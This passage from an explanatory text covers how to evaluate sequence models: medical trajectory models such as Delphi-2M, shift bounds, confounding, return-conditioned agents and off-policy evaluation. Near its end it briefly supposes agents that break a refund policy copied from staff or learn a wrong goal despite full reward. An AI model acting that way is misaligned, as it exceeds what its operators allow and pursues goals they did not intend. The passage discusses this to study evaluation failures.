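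The guaranteed coverage is also an average over questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a standard method on long answers about inventions and landmarks together. The method reached its target overall but not within each topic, while a version that adapts to the question came close to the target on both topics. Coverage also varies with the calibration sample. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the resulting threshold typically covers between 87% and 93% of new cases.

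Exchangeability is hard to ensure for agents. Customers may learn which arguments win refunds, and an agent's changes to a database can affect later cases. An agent also cannot carry out every action in a prediction set, so a person has to choose among them. A deployer might let the agent act alone whenever the set contains a single action, but the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases and may not hold for the single-action cases.

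## Disease histories predicted in another country

Exchangeability also fails when doctors in one country use a model that learned from patients in another. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M, an autoregressive model of disease histories, on data from UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about 500,000 volunteers. They then applied it unchanged to the records of 1.93 million Danes as an external validation, which is a test on data from a different population or institution. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the Danish test covered one year of diagnoses, while the model can generate twenty.

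### How the model generates a diagnosis and its date

Delphi-2M is a transformer with 2.2 million parameters. It predicts 1,256 diagnoses and death, each paired with the age in days at which it first appears in a person's record. It uses sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use as inputs but does not predict them.

At every step, the model outputs a rate λ for each possible event. It treats the events as competitors with random, exponentially distributed waiting times, and the event with the shortest time happens first. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

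probability that event j comes next = λⱼ / Λ, and average time until the next event = 1 / Λ.

Suppose a person faces only three possible diagnoses, with rates of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 per year. The total rate Λ is 0.20 per year, so the next diagnosis comes after five years on average, and it has a 50% chance of being the first of the three. The chance of any diagnosis within a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The software generates a future by drawing an event and a time, adding them to the history, computing new rates and repeating.

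The rates stay constant between events, which is unrealistic for someone who goes twenty years without a diagnosis. The researchers therefore inserted "no event" tokens at random, about one every five years, so the model updates its rates as people age.

Training uses teacher forcing. The loss is the log loss for the next event plus the log loss for the waiting time, which together give the log loss for the event and its date. Summed over a person's record, this loss is close to the whole-sequence log loss analysed in earlier sections.

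### Checking sampled futures

Shmatko and colleagues tested whole generated futures on more than 63,600 UK Biobank participants whose records they had kept out of training. They gave the model each person's history up to age 60, sampled one future up to age 80 and compared it with the real record. Across the whole group, the sampled disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the observed ones.

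Sampled futures matched what happened to individual people far less often. About 17% of the sampled diagnoses were right in the first year, and fewer than 14% after 20 years. Predictions from age and sex alone were right 12% to 13% of the time, so after 20 years the rest of a person's history added less than two percentage points. Even a perfect model could score low on this measure. If a person has a 10% chance of a disease, a sampled future that includes the disease will be right about it only 10% of the time. The University of Copenhagen (2025), where one of the researchers works, describes the model as best suited to predictions for populations.

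Matching population rates is a weak test, however, because a model that used only age and sex could pass it. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, demonstrate the problem with their own model of hospital records. They compared it with a simple program that draws each event based only on how often it followed the previous one in the training data. On intensive-care records, the two reproduced the range of event types equally well, and the simple program matched the timing better. On outpatient records, FlatASCEND's mix of events looked plausible, but its sequences covered a median of 10 days, compared with 154 days for the real ones.

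A more informative check is to sample many futures for each person and use the share that contain an event as that event's predicted probability. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, generated 256 seven-day futures from each of 103,579 points in hospital stays in Tokyo. For all eight outcomes they examined, including death and blood transfusion, the number of real events was close to the number predicted. The test patients were treated in 2023, after the training data ended, but at the same hospital. The method is imprecise for rare events, because an event with a probability of 1% is missing from all 256 futures about 8% of the time. *EveryQuery* (2026) avoids sampling by training a model to predict a specified future event directly, and reports better predictions than an autoregressive baseline.

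Comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies tests calibration. The other common measure, the AUC, is the discrimination score used in the agent study. Here it measures how well the predictions separate people who develop a disease from those who do not, and 0.5 is again chance level. Doubling every predicted rate would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, so an evaluator needs both measures.

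When withheld UK participants were compared with others of the same sex and similar age, Delphi-2M had an average AUC of 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Its predicted rates also matched the observed rates in five-year age groups. Shmatko and colleagues then trained a new copy entirely on generated histories, and it reached an AUC of 0.74 on real people, so the generated histories preserve most of the information the model uses to rank risks.

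### From Britain to Denmark

For the external test, the researchers gave the model each person's history up to a cut-off date, skipped a year and compared its predictions with new diagnoses in the year after that. The gap prevents the model from getting credit for diagnoses that follow within weeks of a related one.

| | UK Biobank | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 471,057 | 1.93 million |
| History ends | mid-2020 | start of 2016 |
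| Diagnoses predicted | July 2021 to July 2022 | January 2017 to January 2018 |
| Average AUC | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation across diseases | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The fall of 0.02 is about a tenth of the model's advantage over chance. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain also tended to be easier to predict in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. Two differences between the tests make the transfer look more impressive. The Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight, which may explain part of the fall. Also, most people in the UK test had contributed earlier records to the training data, whereas the Danes were all new to the model.

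But the researchers tested only the model's rates for a single year, not futures sampled from it, and they removed Danish diagnosis codes that UK Biobank lacks. The paper's main text also gives no calibration result for Denmark, and a model can rank patients well even if all its rates are too low. Danish records go back to 1978, so researchers could start the model from histories that end in 1998 and compare twenty years of generated diagnoses with the real ones.

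### Volunteers and their records

UK Biobank participants are, on average, healthier, wealthier and better educated than the British population, and more of them are white. They also had to survive until recruitment, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no earlier deaths and too few cases of diseases that kill quickly. Delphi-2M learned these gaps along with the real patterns of disease.

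Recruitment created another false pattern. The cohort recorded weight, smoking and alcohol use when people joined, just when deaths could begin to appear in the data. A model could learn that having one's weight recorded raises the risk of death. To break this link, Shmatko and colleagues moved these entries by a random amount, between 20 years earlier and 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened what the model learned about the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

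The diagnoses come from family doctors, hospitals, registries and the participants themselves, and some people's records lack one or more of these sources. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates about ten times higher for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Hospital patients are often sicker, so part of this difference is real. But a hospital diagnosis also shows that the data include that person's hospital records. In Denmark, a national registry covers hospital admissions for everyone, so a missing hospital diagnosis there doesn't suggest missing records.

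Differences in record-keeping can harm predictions much more. Sainsbury and colleagues trained FlatASCEND on intensive-care records from one hospital and applied it unchanged to records from 208 others. Diagnoses made up 1.5% of entries in the first dataset and 18.1% in the second. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its average log loss per event, rose from 6.3 to 776, which is worse than the 220 it would have scored by giving equal probability to all 220 event types. About half an hour of further training on the new hospitals' records reduced the perplexity to 27.4.

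Incompatible diagnosis codes are also part of the problem. Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries* that language models can help predictions carry over between coding systems.

### A bound on failures in a new population

Suppose a failure means that a patient develops a disease after the model rated the risk as low. Each trajectory, consisting of a history and what follows, either contains such a failure or does not. If no trajectory is more than κ times as common in use as in testing, then

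failure rate in use ≤ κ × failure rate in testing.

The failure rate is the total probability of the trajectories on which the model fails. Each of these probabilities can grow by a factor of at most κ, so the failure rate can also grow by at most κ. With κ = 5 and a tested failure rate of 0.1%, the rate in use is at most 0.5%. Total variation gives an additive bound instead. If the two populations differ by 0.05 in total variation, the same failure rate could rise to 5.1%. A known κ can therefore be more useful when failures are rare.

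The ratios at each step multiply, so κ can grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory. If each of 50 steps can be 1.1 times as likely in use as in testing, κ can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A failure rate of 0.1% in testing then guarantees only that the rate in use is below 12%, and a rate of 1% in testing guarantees nothing. Diagnoses were 12 times as common in FlatASCEND's new hospitals, and if that ratio applied at every step, two in a row would be 144 times as common.

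This worst case requires the failures to fall on exactly the trajectories that have become more common. κ also stays constant if people with the same history develop diseases in the same way and only the starting mix differs. For example, a hospital may have more older patients. The ratio then enters only once, however many steps follow.

If something occurs in use but never in the test population, no finite κ exists. Delphi-2M's Danish test covered people aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016, so it gives no upper limit on the failure rate for 30-year-olds. At the hospitals new to FlatASCEND, 0.7% of entries had no counterpart in the model's vocabulary. The model may still do well on patients with such entries, but its results at the original hospital cannot guarantee this.

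An evaluator can rarely determine κ from data alone, because almost every long medical history is unique. Most histories at a new hospital will be missing from the test set, even if they could have appeared in it. The evaluator therefore has to describe patients by a few features, such as age and earlier diagnoses, and assume that other differences do not matter. The failure rate measured in testing is also uncertain. After 300 patients without a failure, its 95% upper limit is 1%, and with κ = 5 the limit in deployment is 5%.

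### Reweighting and recalibration

Reweighting uses the same ratios to estimate the failure rate in the new population instead of bounding it. Suppose 80% of test patients are under 70, with a failure rate of 2%, and 20% are 70 or older, with a failure rate of 10%. The overall failure rate is 3.6%. If 60% of the new population is 70 or older, each younger test patient gets a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 3, which gives an estimate of 6.8%.

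This requires histories from the new population but no outcomes. The evaluator must instead assume that patients with the same recorded features have the same outcomes in both places. Every kind of patient in the new population must also appear in the test data. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. In this example, 1,000 test patients provide only about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. In general, the effective number of patients can shrink by a factor of up to κ, so with κ = 117, the 1,000 patients could provide as little information as nine equally weighted ones.

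*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a related method that measures how unfamiliar each new patient is compared with the patients used to develop a model. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the development data. Evaluators can then compare new patients with the original ones without access to the original records. This helps them separate faults in the model from differences between the populations. The paper illustrates this with Dutch heart patients.

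Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities. In the simplest case, a disease is more common in the new population, but people with the disease have the same mix of characteristics in both populations, and so do people without it. Recalibration then requires only the disease's frequency in each population. If the frequency is 10% in the original population and 30% in the new one, every patient's predicted odds are multiplied by 3.9, so a prediction of 20% becomes 49%.

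If the relation between histories and outcomes has also changed, recalibration needs outcomes from the new population. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested a model on people who had joined a research programme years after those in its training data. The share who developed Alzheimer's disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The AUC held up, but the calibration slope was 2.06 (ideally 1), so the predictions were too moderate. Leaving aside any change in the average, a prediction of 70% should have been about 85%.

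The researchers used outcomes from 205 people to correct this and tested the corrections on other people. Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters, produced a slope statistically compatible with 1. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, overcorrected and produced a slope of 0.14. A small local sample can be enough to fit a simple correction but may be too small for a flexible one.

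Neither correction changes how a model ranks patients, apart from ties, so recalibration cannot fix a low AUC. Adjusting the probability of one disease also does not change the generated futures. To change those, developers have to alter the rates from which the model samples, for example by training it further on local records, as Sainsbury and colleagues did.

### Other hospitals and later years

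Data from a new period can be a harder test for a model than data from a new place. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ReClaim on US insurance claims from 2008 to 2022. They compared it with a model of Delphi's design and with separate models for each disease. The table gives the average AUC as a percentage.

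| Test data | ReClaim | Delphi design | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld claims, 2008–2022 | 75.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Withheld claims, 2023 onward | 67.9 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| EHRShot hospital records | 72.6 | 69.0 | 64.7 |
| Yale New Haven hospital records | 69.7 | 67.7 | 63.8 |

All three lost more accuracy in the later years than in either hospital dataset, and the separate models fell to chance level. The comparison is imperfect because the number of diseases ranges from 1,024 to 1,208. Most years in the hospital datasets overlap with the training period, so testing on them alone would have missed much of the decline. ReClaim's lead over the Delphi design shrank from 6.2 points on the original claims data to 2.0 at Yale, which suggests that part of its advantage was specific to the claims data.

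In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) retrained Delphi's design on 1.7 million patients of a US hospital network. The median AUC was 0.871 for the next diagnosis, typically 42 days away, but 0.713 for new diagnoses in 2024 predicted from records up to the end of 2022. On withheld patients from the training years, the AUC also fell as the forecast got longer, to just above 0.70 at three years, so much of the difference comes from the longer forecast rather than a failure to generalise to later years. For deaths in 2024, the model did worse than a baseline that used only age and sex (0.693 against 0.716). Because the model was retrained, these results support the design but do not test whether Delphi-2M itself would work in the United States.

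Scores from different cohorts may also reflect different tasks. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) applied an unchanged model to four outside cohorts. The median correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.39 to 0.70, compared with 0.52 in the original cohort. But the outside cohorts shared only 8 to 74 types of measurement with the original, so the 0.70 may reflect measurements that were easier to predict.

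### Testing on local records

Local testing is often stronger evidence than a corrected result from elsewhere, because it doesn't require estimating κ or assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. It also reflects the local diagnosis and record-keeping practices that caused FlatASCEND to fail. Yet *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of medical AI, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 (5.5%) of the records it analysed.

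The main obstacle is having too few cases. The ratio of observed to predicted cases has a margin of error of about 20% with 100 observed cases of a disease, and about 40% with 25, the minimum in the Danish test. Observing 100 cases of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 each year requires following about 100,000 people for a year. A single hospital can check common diseases this way but has to pool its data with others for rare ones.

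Evaluators can test a model on old local records immediately because the outcomes are already known, but these records describe past patients and past care, so evaluators also have to repeat the test as new records arrive. Even a model that passes every time predicts outcomes under usual care, not the effect of changing a patient's treatment.

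## Sequence models that choose actions

An accurate model can lead to bad treatment choices when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the treatment and its outcome. A similar problem arises when a sequence model chooses actions itself, either by imitating experts or by aiming for a result its user requests.

### Observing a treatment and setting it

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, but the records leave out severity. The doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases, and it lowers the death rate in both groups.

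| | Share who get the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Of the patients who get the drug, 80% are severely ill, so their death rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 25%. Of those who do not get it, 20% are severely ill, and their death rate is 16%. If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, half of the recipients would be severely ill and 17.5% would die, compared with 25% if it gave the drug to no one.

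A sequence model that matches these records perfectly, with a joint KL of zero, predicts a death rate of 25% after the drug and 16% without it. A hospital that trusted this comparison would stop using the drug, and its overall death rate would rise from 20.5% to 25%.

In the notation of causal inference, the model has learned P(death | drug), while the hospital needs P(death | do(drug)). The operator "do" marks an intervention. If the records included severity, the hospital could calculate the second quantity by averaging over the whole population:

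P(death | do(drug)) = ½ × 30% + ½ × 5% = 17.5%.

Without data on severity, the records are consistent with a wide range of death rates. Half of all patients took the drug and 25% of them died, but nobody knows how the other half would have fared on it. If everyone took the drug, the death rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%. If no one took it, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, but a randomised trial would, because chance decides who gets the drug. With about 460 patients in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 17.5% and 25%.

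### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A model that acts can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box was opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize, but half the time it contains the frog.

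The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. Lowering the training loss cannot prevent this error, because the model already matches the recordings perfectly. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation does not apply, because it requires the expert's policy to be among the candidate policies, and no policy based only on the recorded information can copy an expert who knows more than was recorded.

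*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in text. A language model that does not know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats the name in its own answer as reliable and bases its later text on it.

The formal remedy is to treat the model's past actions as interventions. The model then samples its next action from

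P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

This means updating beliefs on how the world responded, but not on which action the model chose. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is better than any given rival by 6 (0.6/0.1). The loss divides these odds by only 3 (0.75/0.25), so the imitator becomes more confident in the machine. If it treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Two of the three runs that treated choices as the expert's settled on a wrong machine, and one of these played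 it 19 times and won five of its 20 plays. All three runs that treated choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine.

Learning to act this way requires more than recordings. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and, at each step, an expert who knows the hidden facts names the action they would have taken. The loss penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the model's own action goes into the history. DAgger collects its data in much the same way, but it becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the proposed method still needs the expert's advice however good the predictions are.

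Even recordings of every possible sequence are not enough. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording does not show what the model would have found. Another recording that starts with box 2 does not show this either, because in that case the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variables.

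Douglas and colleagues show that a model can correct its overconfident predictions of success without an expert, by training on its own attempts and their real outcomes. They used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, but five changed each time, and only the expert knew them. A small transformer trained on the expert's games learned to predict that the lock would open after the last switch. The KL divergence between its predictions of success and the true probabilities was 1.39, and training on its own games reduced this to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the five changing settings were still hidden from it. They did not test full-scale language models.

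Another approach is to detect when the model lacks information that the experts had. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting two independent expert answers to each question. The model learns to predict the first answer alone, and then the second given the first. If the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the experts had information that the model lacked. In the box example, once the model sees one expert open box 1, its predicted probability that a second expert will do the same rises from 50% to 100%. If the experts were choosing at random, it would stay at 50%. In a navigation task, this test reliably detected unsafe actions even though the training data contained none. However, it requires two experts who face the same hidden facts, and most recordings contain only one response to each situation.

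In more recent work on imitation, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden variables into facts that only the expert knows and disturbances that affect both the situation and the action without the expert's knowledge. An imitator should ignore the false correlations that the disturbances create but try to recover the expert's private knowledge. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) infers part of that knowledge from a trajectory's history. For example, an imitator that cannot see a hazard might infer it from other cars slowing down. In the box example, the history before the choice contains no such clue, so this method could not help.

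### Asking for a high return

Plain imitation also copies the mistakes in the data. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to avoid this by conditioning each action on a desired total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its training sequences, which list the return-to-go (the total reward from that point to the end), the state and the action at every step. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. In use, the operator enters a high return, and the model chooses an action that tended to come before such returns in the data.

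A model that chooses actions by conditioning on a high return can favor actions that succeeded only by luck. Suppose a player can either keep their money or take a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise. Every recorded game with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles. Its expected return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. More data cannot help, because the model already predicts correctly which action preceded a return of 10.

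Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar game with two gambles and a safe action that always pays 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17. In experiments, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with its best setting. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer won a little under 60% of games, and increasing the training data from 250,000 to 5 million frames made no difference.

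Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which the method works with unlimited data:

- **Return coverage:** at least a share α of the recorded trajectories achieve the requested return.
- **Near determinism:** at each step, the world departs from its usual response with probability at most ε.
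- **A consistent target:** after each reward, the operator subtracts it from the return still requested.

For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that

requested return − expected return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in 1,000 achieves the requested return, the bound is about 100, which is no guarantee because the shortfall cannot exceed 10. Requesting a return that few trajectories achieve is therefore risky even in an environment with little randomness.

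Choosing a more modest target does not always help. In one example, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up 1% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Half of the recorded successes then come from the bad action, so a model asked for success chooses it half the time.

In a fully deterministic world, the obstacle is the amount of data the method needs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task of H steps in which finding a good policy this way takes about 10^(H/2) trajectories, or ten billion when H is 20. The method also cannot, in general, combine the good parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. If some trajectories have a good first half and others a good second half, none has the return that both good halves together would earn. Dynamic programming, the classical approach, can join the halves because it estimates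 the value of each state and action separately. It needs data on the individual transitions, but not on the complete sequence.

Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that someone reached it reveals nothing about the world's random responses. A return of 10 fails this test, since the gamble succeeds in 10% of all cases but in 100% of those with that return. Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with an average that does not depend on luck:

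1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help predict the world's responses.
2. The average return of each cluster replaces the individual returns of its trajectories.
3. A Decision Transformer learns from these averages.

All the gambles in the first example would then have a return of −8, whether they won or lost. ESPER earned the maximum of 1 in the game with the safe action. It also won 81% of its games of 2048, while a strong method based on dynamic programming won 70%. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and its results can vary with the clustering.

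*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) applies the same principle and guarantees that the policy achieves the return the operator conditions it on, but it does not solve stitching. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists later variants, including one that conditions on how much better an action is than average and one that uses dynamic programming to relabel the returns, which allows stitching.

In practical use, the requested return can also fail to predict the return achieved. In *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024), Decision Transformers trained on good deterministic rules achieved higher throughput than the rules did, but that throughput showed no clear relation to the throughput requested.

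Even without luck, a model may avoid a good plan because the people in its data rarely completed it. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts. Three diamonds always win, a first choice of hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win. A model trained on these players' games and asked to win therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would always go on to choose three diamonds if it started with diamonds.

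Retraining the model on its own successful games corrects this. The share of games that start with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 in successive rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that with a win-or-lose reward, this process converges to an optimal policy if every action starts with a nonzero probability. Retraining also reduces the influence of luck, because each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate. In the example with the rare good action, a second round would raise that action's share from 50% to 99%. But the model has to act in a faithful simulator or in the real environment, which may be too dangerous when the actions are medical treatments.

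### Evaluating a policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under an older one. The standard method gives each recorded trajectory a weight, the product over all steps of

probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the old policy.

The probabilities of the world's responses cancel because they are the same under both policies. The weighted average of the recorded outcomes then estimates the new policy's result.

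Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the new policy always prescribes the same one. A record has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the new policy at every step, so about 10 in 10,000 records match. Each match gets a weight of 1,024, and every other record gets zero. With 20 steps, 10,000 records would probably contain no match. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the curse of horizon. The data therefore has to cover whole sequences of treatments, because a sequence can be very rare even when each treatment in it is common at every step.

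If the new policy is partly random, the weights are seldom exactly zero but may be very uneven. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) defines as

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

If one record has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

Some methods avoid multiplying over the whole trajectory. One compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the old policy never took an action in some state, more records from that policy do not ensure that this estimate converges to the right answer. Fitted Q evaluation uses regression to predict the eventual outcome of each action, and has to extrapolate where there are few records. Doubly robust methods start from such a prediction and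 use the weights only to correct its errors.

All these methods also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. In the hospital example, half the patients got the drug, so evaluating a policy of treating everyone gives each treated patient's record a weight of 2. The weighted death rate is 25%, the same misleading figure as before.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

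Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the right balance. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system for this problem that Matthieu Komorowski and other researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018.

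*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. Patients in the same state can still differ in ways that a doctor at the bedside notices, and these differences can be hidden confounders.

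The AI Clinician also ranks every possible dose by its estimated value. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that such a search tends to select treatments that cannot be verified from the records, because the estimates for rarely used doses are extrapolations.

*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* points out that old records can make even an obviously dangerous policy look good. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are stable and untreated, and four of them die. The other 20 are critical and treated, and ten of them die. A policy of never treating anyone matches only the 80 untreated records, so its estimated death rate is 5%, compared with the actual rate of 14% across all 100 patients. If all the critical patients died without treatment, the policy's true death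 rate would be 24%. The paper also cites earlier research that considers every off-policy method unreliable for sepsis. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) also describes evaluation as a severe challenge for the field.

Little evidence may remain after weighting, as effective sample sizes in intensive care show. The table covers *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, about a sedative, and *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, about low blood pressure.

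| Policy | Patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Sedative dosing, original cohort | 2,531 | 3 |
| Sedative dosing, external cohort | 274 | 8 |

| Blood-pressure policies | 1,000 | 705–785 |

The blood-pressure policies do much better because they give advice only where doctors have treated similar patients in several reasonable ways. Staying close to current practice makes the policies easier to evaluate but limits how much they can change that practice.

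In Pei and colleagues' policy from November 2026, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight doses, and a separate value model selects the one with the best estimated outcome. The table compares two estimates of each policy's value on 500 patients, on a scale from −1 (every patient dies) to 1 (every patient survives).

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate |
|---|---|---|
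| Random doses | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Doctors | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Language model with selection | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The estimate of −1.50 is impossible on this scale. The policy in the style of the AI Clinician is also better than the doctors by one method and much worse by the other. The new policy scores higher than the doctors by both methods, and its advantage in the doubly robust estimate is 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). But its value of 0.88 would mean that no more than about 6% of patients died, compared with 15% in the records, which is hard to believe. Pei and colleagues caution against reading the values as changes in mortality. They report a low effective sample size for every policy that departs from the doctors' estimated behaviour. They also had to cap nearly half of the step weights, and they acknowledge that unmeasured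 factors may affect the results. At a second hospital, the advantage was 0.06 and the interval included zero.

Prospective studies can avoid some of these problems, but they don't always. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on a study of TREWS, which warns of sepsis but does not recommend doses, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not address it. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain part of the gap. Researchers would have to assign the use of a dosing policy at random to learn whether it saves lives.

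### Logs of language agents

Companies that run language agents face a similar evaluation problem when they want to replace an old agent with a new one. Hidden confounding is easier to avoid here than in a hospital. If the logs contain everything the old agent received as input, its choices can depend only on logged information and the random sampling of tokens. This no longer holds if people steered the agent using information missing from the logs.

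Coverage is much worse for LLM agents because their actions are free text. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new agents on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text world. The trajectory weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so a single trajectory can determine the whole estimate.

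Liu and colleagues instead trained a world model on the old agent's logs to predict how the environment will respond to an action. The new agent then acts on that prediction, and the two alternate until the task ends. Across six comparisons, the predicted ranking of policies had an average correlation of 0.82 with their real ranking. The average correlation was 0.48 for the best older method and −0.61 for weighting whole trajectories, which is worse than a random ranking.

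Most of these comparisons involved only five policies, versions of one agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Ranking these is easier than ranking two competent agents. In one household comparison, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Even a correct ranking does not show how often the best agent will fail. The experiments also did not cover agents whose actions lie entirely outside the logs, where a world model would have to extrapolate the environment's response.

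*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses a case in which people have rated a few of an old model's responses and a developer wants to evaluate a new model. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities needed for weighting, so the method matches old and new responses by meaning. It then combines automatic judges' scores with a correction based on the human ratings. The method did better than the alternatives in the paper's experiments, but the correction can be only as good as the match. If the new model gives a kind of answer that the old one never gave, there are no human ratings to check the judges' scores for it.

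Liu and colleagues suggest first using the logs to rank candidate agents, then doing a small number of live runs with those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart. Live runs would also show how the environment responds to actions the old agent never took.

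## Agents that behaved differently outside their training and tests

Live runs can also reveal that the training data or reward doesn't express what people want, which no comparison with the training data would show. Suppose a company trains an agent on recordings of its staff, and the agent's distribution over whole trajectories is within 0.01 of theirs in total variation. If the staff break the refund policy in 5% of cases, the agent will break it in 4% to 6% even though the guarantee holds.

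Reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward instead of demonstrations, and the same gap can appear. An agent can earn the highest possible reward on every training task and still have learned the wrong goal, if that goal and the right one lead to the same actions in training.

### A coin that moved

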